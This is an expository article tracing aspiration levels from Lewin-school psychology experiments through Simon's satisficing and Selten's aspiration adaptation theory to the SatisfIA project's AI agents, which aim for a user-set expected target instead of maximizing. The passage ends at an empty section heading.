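# Aspiration levels in psychology and economics, and AI agents that pursue targets instead of maximizing

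## The level of aspiration in psychology and Simon's satisficing

A level of aspiration is the result that a person or agent sets as a target for the next attempt or choice. It divides the possible results into good enough and not good enough. A runner who wants to finish in under fifty minutes has one, and so does someone who will not sell a car for less than $4,000. Psychologists around Kurt Lewin in Berlin began to study such targets in the laboratory around 1930. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on them, in which a person searches only until they find an acceptable option. The economist Reinhard Selten later worked out how a decision maker might adjust several targets at once, and a research project called SatisfIA now designs AI agents that aim to hit a target.

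Such a target has no role in the standard economic model of choice. The model describes a maximizer, an agent that searches for the action with the highest expected value of some objective function. For a maximizer, no result is good enough while a better one is available. People plainly do set targets, but there is a dispute over whether this is a different way of choosing or maximizing under another description. The psychologists' own theory treats it as maximizing.

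### The standard experiment

Tamara Dembo, a student of Lewin's, coined the German term *Anspruchsniveau*, which became "level of aspiration" in English. Her colleague Ferdinand Hoppe published the founding study, *Erfolg und Misserfolg*, in 1930. According to Sternek, his main finding was that people feel successful when their score meets the target they had set, rather than when they reach any particular score.

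Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the research in 1944 and described the experiment as a sequence of four events, which Lukesch lays out along a time line in *Verborgene Aspekte der Leistungsmotivation*. A person performs a task, states a target for the next trial, performs again, and reacts to the new result. The goal discrepancy is the target minus the previous performance, and it is usually slightly positive because most people aim a little above what they have just done. The attainment discrepancy is the new performance minus the target. Someone who scores 12, aims for 14 and then scores 13 has improved but failed to reach the target.

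A dart-throwing study by Harvey and Sherif (1951), *Level of aspiration as a case of judgmental activity*, illustrates the usual procedure. They tested 140 high school and college students in pairs of sweethearts, friends, or rivals who had recently fought or were after the same boy or girl. They wanted to see whether affection or hostility affects a forecast. Each student took ten practice throws and fifty test throws from fifteen feet, with scores from 0 to 20. Before every test throw, the thrower wrote down and called out the score they expected, while the partner privately wrote down a forecast of the same throw. In an earlier study with husbands and wives, or parents and children, Carolyn Sherif had found no significant difference between how people judged their own future throws and how they judged their partner's.

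Harvey and Sherif asked for the score that the thrower "actually" expected, which is a forecast at least as much as a goal. Other experimenters used different procedures. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* (Ricciuti, 1951) sorts those that had accumulated since Dembo and Hoppe, with tasks ranging from motor skills to verbal problems. Results from different laboratories therefore do not all measure quite the same thing.

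### What moves the target

The best-known finding, from Hoppe, is that people usually raise their target after reaching it and lower it after missing it. Margarete Jucknat reported the same pattern in 1937. As Sternek explains, Hoppe held that the successes or failures had to recur, since a single one could be chance, and that the person had to attribute them to their own actions.

Some of Hoppe's subjects broke the rule. A few carried on despite repeated failure, and others stopped abruptly after one success. To explain these cases, he distinguished the momentary target from an ideal goal behind it, which stays fairly constant but seems more real as performance approaches it and less real as performance falls away. He also supposed that people try to keep their self-esteem as high as possible. Quitting after a success protects self-esteem, and refusing to give up a high ambition does too,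 though less obviously.

People also adjust their targets in response to other people's results. Dwight Chapman and John Volkmann told their subjects what another group had supposedly scored on the same task. The group was either literary critics or workers on the W.P.A., the American relief programme of the Depression. Subjects lowered their targets when told the critics' score and raised them when told the relief workers'. Harvey and Sherif list Festinger's 1942 experiment among several that confirmed the effect of "superior" and "inferior" standards.

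A longer history of success or failure also affects aspiration levels. Sears compared academically successful and unsuccessful schoolchildren, and interpreted their estimates as the result of both cultural pressure to excel and each child's awareness of how they compared with the norm. Lukesch reports that targets varied enormously among children who often failed, with some aiming far above their past performance and others clearly below it.

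Incentives also affect the targets people set, which bears on whether target-setting is a kind of maximizing. In *Level of aspiration behaviour in relation to payoffs and costs*, Feather varied the points that a trial could earn. When the payoff was low, people who succeeded earned only the number they had announced, so anything they scored above it added nothing; when it was high, they earned their actual score. When the cost was high, people who failed earned nothing; when it was low, they kept their actual score. Goal discrepancies were larger when the payoff was low and when the cost was low, as they would be if people were trying to collect points.

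### The 1944 theory

Lewin and his co-authors explained the choice of a target by weighing hope against fear. Each level of difficulty has a positive valence, the attraction of succeeding there, and a negative valence, the repulsion of failing there. Success at a hard level attracts more than success at an easy one, and failure at an easy level hurts more than failure at a hard one. Drawing on work by Sibylle Escalona, they multiplied each valence by the person's own estimate of its probability. Stephens (1968), in *The Relationship of Expectancy of Success to Objective Probability*, sets the theory out in equations which, with the repulsion of failure written as a positive number, come to this for any level *n*:

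net attraction of *n* = (attraction of success at *n* × probability of success at *n*) − (repulsion of failure at *n* × probability of failure at *n*)

The person chooses the level at which the net attraction is highest. The figures in the following example are invented.

| Level | Chance of success | Value of success | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Net attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
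| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 |

The middle level has the highest result. For a person who dreads failure twice as much, the three results become −0.3, −1.0 and −0.1. The hard level is now highest, because nobody need feel ashamed of missing it. This may explain the behavior of the children who often failed and aimed far too high.

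John Atkinson's 1957 model makes the same point more compactly. He set the attraction of success at 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability of success, and the repulsion of failure at *P*. If *M*s and *M*f are the strengths of a person's motives to succeed and to avoid failure, the expression reduces to (*M*s − *M*f) × *P* × (1 − *P*). When the motive to succeed is stronger, this is highest at even odds. When the motive to avoid failure is stronger, it is lowest there, so the person should prefer tasks that are either very easy or nearly hopeless. The evidence that Stephens cites mostly agrees. In a shuffleboard game, players with a strong motive to succeed shot from moderately difficult distances, while players with a strong fear of failure preferred the extremes. In make-believe betting, people with a high need for achievement favoured intermediate odds significantly more often than others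 did when the expected value was 30 cents. At 300 dollars, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

The Lewin theory closely resembles expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the largest sum. One difference is that utility theorists generally treat the value of an outcome as independent of its probability, while in the Lewin theory success is worth more *because* it is unlikely. A 1959 experiment by Norman Feather, which Stephens also describes, separated the two influences. When people merely wished for an object, they wanted it more as it became harder to get, but when they had to commit themselves to a choice, they leaned towards what they were likely to get. In a later study, Feather told people that their chance of solving an anagram puzzle was 20, 50 or 80 percent, and they overestimated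 low chances and underestimated high ones. He suspected that the value of a success was affecting their estimates of its probability. If so, the theory is hard to test, because an experimenter cannot measure one factor while holding the other constant.

In the 1944 theory, a person clearly sets their target by maximizing. They score each available level by how satisfied with themselves they expect to be, and choose the level with the highest score.

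### Simon's satisficing

Simon, by contrast, wanted the target to make maximization unnecessary. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins with the demands of the classical theory. To maximize expected value, a person must list the possible actions, know the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities, and place every outcome on one consistent scale of payoffs. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity. Giarlotta and Petralia cover the paper in *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024), part of a series on milestones in their field.

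Simon's first simplification was to let the payoff take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The decision maker looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes and for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. When options come up one after another, the decision maker takes the first satisfactory one without considering whether a later one would have been better.

Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon anticipated the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One answer is that the seller may never face both offers at once, if buyers arrive one at a time and he must accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next. Another is that if extra money matters less and less above some point, a two-valued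 payoff may approximate his real preferences well enough.

The method can greatly reduce computation. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions in chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100. He noted that the method works only if the positions a player can recognize as won make up a good share of those that really are won.

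Simon let the level of aspiration change, because a fixed target could be too high for any option to meet or so low that almost any option would. The level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this "a vague principle" and did not give it a formula. He also noted that people can respond to a fruitless search by considering a wider range of options while keeping the same target, and he described those who do more of this as more persistent. In what he called crude empiricism, he had given students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options offered and tried to invent safer ones.

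Simon's 1955 paper took less from the psychologists than the shared vocabulary suggests. He remarks that psychological theory would place the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory at the "aspiration level", and he credits the rise and fall of that level with "a good psychological foundation", but he names no psychologist. Near the start he writes that existing psychology is too far from what economics needs, and that he will draw on common experience. He did not adopt the valence theory, since a seller who had to compute net attractions before settling on a price would be maximizing again. His rule for moving the target resembles Hoppe's, but Hoppe's subjects adjusted to successes and failures that they could credit to themselves, whereas Simon's house seller adjusts to what the market happens to bring him.

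The 1955 paper describes satisficing but doesn't use the word. It appears in the 1956 sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", where Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality, his term for rational choice with limited knowledge and computing power. The sequel shows why through an imagined creature that needs only food and wanders over bare ground dotted with small heaps of it. The creature can see a short way ahead and walks to a heap when one comes into view. If each newly visible spot holds food with probability *p*, and the creature can inspect *n* spots before it starves, it eats in time with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of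 0.001, a creature that can inspect 1,000 spots succeeds 63 percent of the time, and one that can inspect 5,000 succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Its chance of survival depends on how densely the food is spread and how long it can go without eating, so it doesn't need to rank the heaps.

### The search-cost objection

An economist can reply that none of this departs from maximizing. Search takes time and money, so a seller who stops at the first acceptable offer may have judged that waiting longer would cost more than it would bring in. In that case he is maximizing an objective function that includes the cost of search. Sympathetic summaries can encourage this reading. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Herbert Alexander Simon* starts from the fact that information is costly and presents satisficing partly as the use of rules of thumb that reduce information gathering and thinking, such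 as saving 10 percent of after-tax income every month.

Simon had anticipated this. He granted that if payoffs and the costs of finding alternatives could both be measured in money, one could combine them in a weighted sum and speak of an optimal degree of persistence. In an appendix he worked out the optimum for the house. The owner's best acceptance price today equals the sale price he can expect if the house does not sell today and he sets the best possible prices from tomorrow on. If there is a final day on which the house is sure to sell, he can compute the prices backwards from that day.

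In an invented example, the owner receives one offer on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must accept the third if he has refused the first two. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on day two he should accept any offer of at least $15,000. With that rule, he can expect $16,000 if he refuses the first offer, so on day one he should accept only an offer of at least $16,000. His expected sale price is then $16,667. A satisficer who holds out for $15,000 on both of the first two days can expect $16,333. The objection is therefore correct in this case, because an owner who knows the odds gains by computing, but he gains only 2 percent.

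Suppose instead that the market has weakened without the owner's knowledge, and the offers are now $9,000, $12,000 or $15,000. The calculating owner still trusts the old odds, so he refuses every offer on day one and can expect $13,000. The satisficer who holds out for $15,000 can expect $13,667, the most anyone could expect in this market. But his result depends on the target he chose. If he had held out for $20,000, he would have done worse than the calculating owner in both markets. Still, the calculation's advantage came entirely from knowing the odds, and a real seller seldom knows them.

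In reply, Simon observed that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers in every later period to find the optimal price, but needs none of that information to act on a price once he has it. A seller without the information starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers he receives until he accepts one, without calculating any probabilities.

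The reply works well against the claim that satisficers are secretly computing an optimum. It works less well against the weaker claim that an observer who knew all the odds could judge one aspiration level better than another by expected value. Simon did not deny this, and wrote that the two viewpoints are far from antithetical and that adjusting the level may itself be rational in some wider sense.

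Simon had a second reason for resisting the objection, which would hold even with better information about costs. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige may have no weights for trading one of these factors against another. Without weights, there is no single sum to maximize, with or without search costs. Simon suggested giving each factor its own aspiration level and accepting a job that meets them all.

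## Selten's theory of adjusting several goals

A job seeker with a separate target for each factor may find that no job meets them all. Simon's principle that targets fall after a fruitless search does not specify which of them should fall. Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann proposed an answer in a 1962 German paper. Selten set it out more formally in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996), as a general model of behavior that is rational within limits but does not optimize. In this theory, the decision maker pursues several goals at once and never combines them into a single number.

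Simon had doubted that people possess such a number. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, argued that they could not reliably possess one. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, and their probability judgments must be too. Checking a set of such judgments for consistency is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. The argument is strongest for large sets of judgments. A manager with three goals and a handful of options could check all the judgments involved, but might still have no rate at which to trade market share for profit.

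### Targets on a grid

Goal variables are quantities that the decision maker wants to increase but has no common measure for trading off against each other. Selten's examples are profit and market share. The decision maker picks a target for each variable from a scale of separate values, such as whole millions of dollars. An aspiration level is a set of targets, one for each variable, and all the possible aspiration levels form a grid.

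An aspiration level is feasible if some plan would reach all of its targets at once. The decision maker does not know which levels are feasible, but can form an expectation about any particular one or ask someone who can work it out. Selten compares this to top managers who ask their departments whether they could deliver a certain profit and sales volume. The managers set the targets, and the departments choose the instruments, such as prices and advertising budgets.

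The theory uses two preferences about procedure in place of a utility function. The urgency order ranks the goal variables by how much the decision maker wants to raise each one's target next. The retreat variable is the one whose target the decision maker lowers when no plan can reach all the targets. Both can change from one point of the grid to another, so a firm might put cash first when it is short of cash and profit first once it has a comfortable reserve.

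The decision maker starts from the last period's aspiration level and proceeds as follows:

1. If the level is not feasible, lower the target for the retreat variable by one step. Repeat until the level is feasible.
2. Raise the target for the most urgent variable by one step. If the new level is not feasible, undo the step and try the next most urgent variable.
3. After each successful step, repeat step 2 from the new level.
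4. When no single step up is feasible, stop and carry out the plan that belongs to the current level.

### A firm in a bad year

Suppose a firm has goals for profit, market share and its cash reserve. It adjusts its profit and cash targets in steps of $1 million and its market share target in steps of 2 percentage points. Last year it reached $6 million in profit, a 20 percent market share and $4 million in cash. This year a competitor has cut prices. To make the example easy to check, suppose the three numbers could add up to at most 30 last year and can add up to at most 27 now. The managers don't know this rule and learn only whether each combination they ask about is feasible. Cash is the most urgent goal, followed by profit and then market share, which is also the retreat variable.

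| Profit ($m) | Market share (%) | Cash ($m) | Feasible? | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 4 | No | Lower market share |
| 6 | 18 | 4 | No | Lower market share again |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | Yes | Raise cash |
| 6 | 16 | 5 | Yes | Raise cash again |
| 6 | 16 | 6 | No | Undo, try profit |
| 7 | 16 | 5 | No | Undo, try market share |
| 6 | 18 | 5 | No | Undo and stop |

The firm settles on targets of $6 million, 16 percent and $5 million. It could not raise any of them by a step without lowering another. A maximizer who valued all three goals would also choose a combination like this, but only after comparing it with the other such combinations on the grid, whereas Selten's decision maker stops at the first one it reaches.

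### Risk and time as goals

Selten treats risk as one more goal variable, so the decision maker needs no probabilities. His example is a financial institution that makes two kinds of investment. Its managers can set a target for the highest default rates at which the institution would still be solvent, and a higher target means more safety. They only have to sort possible events into those worth guarding against and the rest, which Selten considers much easier than estimating a probability distribution. This sorting still requires a crude judgment about likelihood, because managers with no idea which default rates were far-fetched would not know where to set the target.

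The resources used in deciding can also be goal variables. A manager might aim to settle the budget within ten days and allow more time only if the other targets cannot be sorted out by then. This suggests another reply to the economist who wants to include the cost of search in the objective function. The manager limits the time directly instead of assigning it a cost, and so never has to work out how much calculation is worthwhile.

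### Does the starting point matter too much?

The result of the procedure depends on where the decision maker starts and which goal they are willing to lower. If profit had been the retreat variable, the firm in the example would have cut its profit target from $6 million to $3 million and kept the other two unchanged. If it had started from feasible targets of $4 million, 16 percent and $4 million, it would have raised cash three times and ended with $7 million in cash and only $4 million in profit. The owner would probably prefer one of these results to the others, and an economist could argue that this preference begins to reveal a utility function.

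Selten answered the complaint that the procedure fails to optimize by saying that the theory describes how people decide and does not promise them the best result. The computer scientists Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, quote a passage from his 1998 paper in which he called the theory "a useful point of departure for theory construction" and expected experiments to force changes. But in his 2011 lecture he also claimed that the procedure performs better than impulsive decisions based only on recent feedback. Harstad and Selten (2013), in *Bounded-Rationality Models*, concede that the optimizing model keeps compelling advantages and that alternatives to it have made little headway.

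### The simulated monopoly

If the theory is meant to describe behavior, it needs evidence, and for decades it had very little. According to an autobiographical passage on the quotation page *Reinhard Selten*, Selten came to think that speculative work like the 1962 paper was "of limited value" because nobody can work out the structure of such behavior by thought alone.

In the main experiment, each participant ran a computer-simulated monopoly for 50 periods and was asked to earn as much total profit as possible. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch reported early results in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008) and analyzed data from 63 participants in the journal version, *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (2012). Participants knew which variables influenced which others and where there were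 delays, but had no figures for the size of any effect. They could choose any short-term variables as goals, such as current profit, quality or brand awareness, and set a target for each. The software then showed whether the targets were feasible and whether there was room for improvement.

In 92 percent of cases, participants' goals at the end of a period included more than one variable. Selten tested three predictions on these cases: participants raise exactly one target when the targets are feasible and improvable, lower exactly one when they are infeasible, and accept them and move to the next period when they are feasible but not improvable. A vague theory can be right often by allowing almost any change, so he took the share of correct predictions and subtracted the share of possible changes that the predictions allowed. A theory that was right 80 percent of the time but allowed half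 of the possible changes would score 30 points. By this measure, the three predictions did well compared with those in other experimental studies.

Participants could move several targets at once or change their goals at any time, so the software did not force them to behave as predicted. But it prompted them for goals and targets and gave them correct feedback on feasibility, which real managers seldom get. The results are therefore good evidence of how people adjust targets when they have such a tool, but weaker evidence that they would think in these terms without one.

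Participants earned more if they more often chose goals that let them control current profit, quality and brand awareness together. Someone who watches only current profit can raise it by neglecting quality, but loses customers later. The most successful participant had suitable goals in every period and earned more than 94 percent of the maximum, which the experimenters computed from equations that participants never saw. Participants who kept the same goals also tended to earn more. Both findings are correlations, and participants who understood the market better may simply have chosen better goals and had less reason to change them.

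Many participants reached a nearly stationary situation, in which they kept roughly the same targets for several periods. Under the theory, they had no reason to leave it, but Selten and colleagues found that some deliberately broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable one. This may be because the task gave them a single measure, total profit, for comparing such situations, whereas Selten's theory assumes that people have no such measure.

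A second experiment tested the theory's treatment of risk. Participants ran a financial institution in a world with rare but severe crises. They knew they would very probably face at least one crisis, but not how high default rates would then be. Those who stayed solvent had followed the three predictions more closely than those who went bankrupt. A control group, which could not set goals and chose investments directly, took on more and more risk as quiet periods went by, while the goal-setters' risk stayed steadier. Selten explains that the quiet periods made the control group bolder without teaching them anything about crises, and that people who had to set a safety target noticed that these periods taught them nothing. The comparison supports setting such a target, but it does not show that the urgency order or the single steps helped. No group tried to maximize expected profit using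 estimated probabilities.

### Programs that people write

In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (2009), Avi Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus looked for the same habits in problems that do have an optimal solution. They examined computer agents written by students, whose grades depended on how well the agents performed.

One group of students wrote 41 agents to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a store cost 15. The best strategy is to buy as soon as the lowest price seen so far is 789 or less, because at 789 the expected saving from one more visit equals its cost. This threshold stays the same however many stores the agent has visited. None of the students used this strategy. About 30 of the agents bought at once if they found a price below some threshold, but otherwise settled for the cheapest offer after a fixed number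 of stores. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpret this as a retreat. Simon's house seller behaves the same way, so this result is little reason to prefer Selten's theory to Simon's.

The students' agents paid about 830 on average, including search costs, roughly 5 percent more than the optimum. This fits the review *Satisficing*, in which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing is usually inferior when the odds are known but can do better when nobody can determine the best action. Students told to maximize did not do statistically significantly better than students told to copy their own habits.

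Another 57 students wrote agents to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product over 50 periods. An agent could have deduced the two unknown constants from the first two periods and then looked up the best values in a table prepared beforehand. Again, no student did this, and average profit was 32 percent below the optimum. Three judges, one of them an author, classified an average of 77 percent of the agents as consistent with aspiration adaptation, mainly because the agents dealt with one variable before the other. But about half of these agents searched only for a price or only for a quality and set the other by a fixed formula, which Rosenfeld and Kraus call a trivial case. Without them, the share falls to 39 percent. The judges also disagreed about how many agents searched first for a price and then for a quality, counting 9, 14 and 23.

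Selten's theory is about adjusting goals, but these agents adjusted instruments, and the people who wrote them had a formula that connected price and quality to profit. Rosenfeld and Kraus acknowledge both differences and regard their results as extending the theory to new cases. A more cautious reading is that people tend to work on one variable at a time and stop when it seems good enough, even when they could do better by considering all the variables together.

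The habit does not come from programming. For their journal paper, Rosenfeld and Kraus asked people to describe their strategies in plain words. Five judges found an average of 28 out of 53 descriptions consistent with the theory in the television problem, and 15 out of 20 in the monopoly problem. In the paper's simulated negotiations over a job offer with six issues, such as salary and working hours, people raised an average of 1.38 demands and lowered 1.37 in each offer. They typically asked for more on one issue and conceded on another. Selten's decision maker also changes few targets at a time, but does not raise one and lower another in the same step.

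Two automated negotiators, called QO and KB, also changed few issues per offer, although their designers did not use Selten's theory. QO's choice of which issues to change was closer to people's, but KB reached better agreements when negotiating with people. Rosenfeld and Kraus recommend using the theory to build agents that simulate people or interact with them. They leave open whether the strategies that fit the theory in their two optimization problems performed better than the others.

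## The SatisfIA project's agents and how they work

The SatisfIA project designs AI agents for tasks in which more may not be better, whereas Selten's decision maker wants more of every goal variable and settles for a feasible combination. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the project, which has had about 15 part-time volunteers. The project's agents try to bring an expected result to a value, or into a range, that the user has chosen.

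### The case against maximizing

Heitzig argues that a powerful agent may sacrifice something people care about for a slightly higher score if it maximizes an objective function that leaves that thing out. Maximizing would be safe only if people wrote down exactly the right function, and Heitzig doubts that anyone can. He concludes that a powerful agent should get a bounded task instead.

Heitzig's example in *SatisfIA*, a 2023 call for collaborators, is an AI butler that makes tea. The user asks for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes and for at most $1 worth of resources, with at least a 95 percent probability of success. A maximizer's task would be to make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible, with the highest possible probability. His version still leaves some room for maximizing, because an agent could push the time and cost towards zero, or the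 probability of success towards 100 percent, and still meet the user's conditions. Setting both upper and lower limits, such as a probability of 95 to 97 percent, would remove that room.

Two simple models in *[Aspiration-based designs] A. Damages from misaligned optimization*, an appendix from July 2024, illustrate how maximizing a mistaken function can go wrong. In the first, an agent spends a household's budget on several goods. The household's utility is the sum of each good's value times the logarithm of the amount bought, so the best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its value. The agent has only estimates of these values. If there are two goods with values 3 and 6, but the agent estimates them at 0.2 and 1.2, it spends a seventh of the budget on the first good instead of a third. As the estimate for a good approaches zero, the agent buys almost none of it and the household's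 loss grows without limit.

The team then ranked 1,000 random spending plans by estimated utility and compared the ranking with true utility, averaging over many simulated households. When a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 3, higher-ranked plans were better on average all the way to the top. When it was wrong by a factor of about 20, true utility fell sharply among the top 50 plans, and the plan at the 95th percentile was better than the one ranked first. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable when it is used as a target. But the team expects the effect to disappear if the agent knows how unreliable its estimates are and allows for it, so the model is evidence against overconfident maximizers more than against maximizers in general.

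In the second model, a person ranks 20 sample states of the world, with small errors, and the agent infers a utility function from the ranking. In about a quarter of 100 simulations, the state that the agent rated highest out of 1,000 was among the worst 200. A random choice would be among the worst 200 in 20 percent of cases, and with only 100 simulations the difference could be due to chance. The agent's choice was also among the best 100 about a quarter of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. The agent had very little information, since it had to infer a function with 1,024 coefficients from a ranking of 20 states. The two models support Heitzig's worry about maximizing, but they do not test his alternative, because neither includes an agent that pursues a target.

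### Aiming for the target itself

The project grew out of a 2023 internship in which Clément Dumas, supervised by Heitzig, adapted a learning algorithm to pursue a target. In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) rejected Simon's definition of satisficing for this purpose because a maximizer would count as a satisficer. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a later post about the same work, compares the three kinds of agent using an apple harvest. A maximizer harvests as many apples as possible. A satisficer harvests at least a given number, so it may still harvest the whole orchard, while the new agent harvests that number on average.

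This objection applies more to the satisficer's goal than to Simon's procedure, which stops at the first acceptable option. But Simon's house seller only chooses among offers that buyers bring him. An AI agent that invents its own plans might come up with an extreme one first, and a rule that accepts anything above the target would allow it.

According to SatisfIA's website, a satisficer has an objective function for which more is better, but stops short of the maximum. SatisfIA's agents instead use an evaluation metric, a quantity that matters for the task but for which more is not assumed to be better. Examples are the number of apples in the house and the global mean temperature.

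Simon is the only older theorist the project cites for the idea. Dumas's report cites his 1956 article, as does the project's main academic paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). Neither cites Lewin or Selten, so any similarity to their theories is not evidence that they influenced the project.

### The basic algorithm

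Heitzig's team switched from learning to planning so they could study the agent's decisions separately from the difficulties of learning. They published the basic algorithm in April 2024 in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*. The agent starts with a model of its task, a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each step changes the evaluation metric, and the sum of these changes over the task is the Total. The user sets an aspiration, in the simplest case a single number, and the agent has to make the expected Total equal to it.

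A target does not by itself rule out extreme behavior. Suppose the agent could bring about any expected Total from 0 to 6 and the target is 3. It could meet the target by tossing a coin at the start and then either maximizing or minimizing the Total until the end. An agent that used this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions that fit the target.

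Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected Total still attainable from each state, and after each action in that state. These are the feasibility intervals. At every step, the agent then does the following:

1. Give each action a target of its own. If the current target lies inside the action's feasibility interval, keep it. Otherwise, move it to the nearest end of the interval.
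2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random. The probability of the higher one is (current target − lower target) ÷ (higher target − lower target). If the two targets are equal, any probability will do.
4. Take the chosen action, observe the new state and rescale the target. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's interval, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's interval.

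Step 4 is called aspiration propagation. Step 2 leaves the choice of the two actions open, and the project hopes to use that freedom to make the agent safer.

### Shopping for apples

In the project's example, the agent is at home and can get apples from a market. It can walk there, which always works, or take a bus, which arrives before closing time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the agent home with nothing. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples. The household wants 2.5 apples on average.

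| Action | Lowest expected Total | Highest expected Total | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the lower action and walking as the higher one. It walks with probability (2.5 − 0) ÷ (3 − 0) = 5/6. At the market its target is 3, so it buys one pack. The household gets three apples five times out of six and none otherwise, for an average of 2.5.

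If the agent's two picks are staying at home and taking the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus can meet the target without any mixing. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the bus's interval from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, where the interval runs from 3 to 6, its new target is 3.75, again a quarter of the way up. If it misses the market, the target drops to 0. To average 3.75 apples at the market, it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The household ends up with no apples a third of the time, three apples half of the time and six apples a sixth of the time. The average is still 2.5, but the results vary more than with walking.

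The intervals for walking and taking the bus both contain a target of 3.5 apples. If the agent picks these two actions, it can toss a coin to choose between them. Its target stays at 3.5 apples after walking and rises to 5.25 after a successful bus ride.

The agent's target rises if it reaches the market by bus and falls if it doesn't, much as Hoppe's subjects raised their targets after success and lowered them after failure. But the agent's target rises only because good outcomes must make up for bad ones to keep the average at 2.5. The agent also adjusts its target in response to luck, whereas Hoppe thought that people had to attribute a result to their own actions. The similarity ends once the agent has collected apples, because its target covers only what is still to come. If an agent has a target of 14 apples and picks six, with no chance involved, its target falls to eight even though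 it has just succeeded.

### The guarantee and its limits

The project team proved that the expected Total exactly equals the user's target if the model correctly predicts the probabilities of the next states and the target lies inside the starting state's feasibility interval. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and no way to return to an earlier one, though the team expects that it could relax these assumptions.

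The proof works because neither the choice of an action nor the rescaling changes the average. In step 3, the agent sets the probability so that the two actions' targets average out to the current one. For step 4, the lowest expected Total after an action is an average over the possible next states, each counted at the change on the way there plus the lowest expected Total from there on. The highest is an average of the same kind. So if the agent's new target is a quarter of the way up in every possible next state, the average is a quarter of the way up the action's interval. For the bus, the numbers are:

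- lowest: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2
- highest: 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4
- target: 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5

The proof begins at the end of the task, where nothing more can change and the target is 0, and works backwards one step at a time to the start.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the bus really arrived only a third of the time, the agent would still aim for 3.75 apples on arrival, and the household would get 1.25 on average, half of what it asked for. The agent also cannot meet a target of seven apples, since it can buy six at most. Selten's decision maker would lower an infeasible target, but the basic algorithm has no step for that.

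Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only the average. This suits a household that eats about 21 apples a week and wants to keep five in reserve. The household can set each week's target at 26 minus its current stock, so that a bad week leads to a larger order the next week. The guarantee is much less useful for a task that happens only once, such as managing the climate.

The agent can avoid extremes or keep its results steady, but it cannot always do both. Moving a target to the nearest end of an action's interval keeps the results fairly steady, but if the agent then takes that action, it must maximize or minimize from then on. In the first shopping example, an agent that has walked to the market must buy as few apples as it can, which is three. That is harmless, but in a more dangerous environment the minimum or maximum could be what the user wanted to avoid.

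The team considered rescaling instead of clipping in step 1, so that a target halfway up the state's interval would also be halfway up each action's interval. This avoids extremes more often but makes the results vary more. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and its target is one apple. With rescaling, buying nothing on the first day gets a target of 0.5 and buying an apple gets 1.5, so the agent tosses a coin. Either way, its target for the second day is 0.5, so it tosses a coin again. It ends up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With the basic algorithm, the agent always ends up with exactly one apple, because its target for the second day is one if it bought nothing on the first day and zero if it bought an apple.

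### Ranges instead of single values

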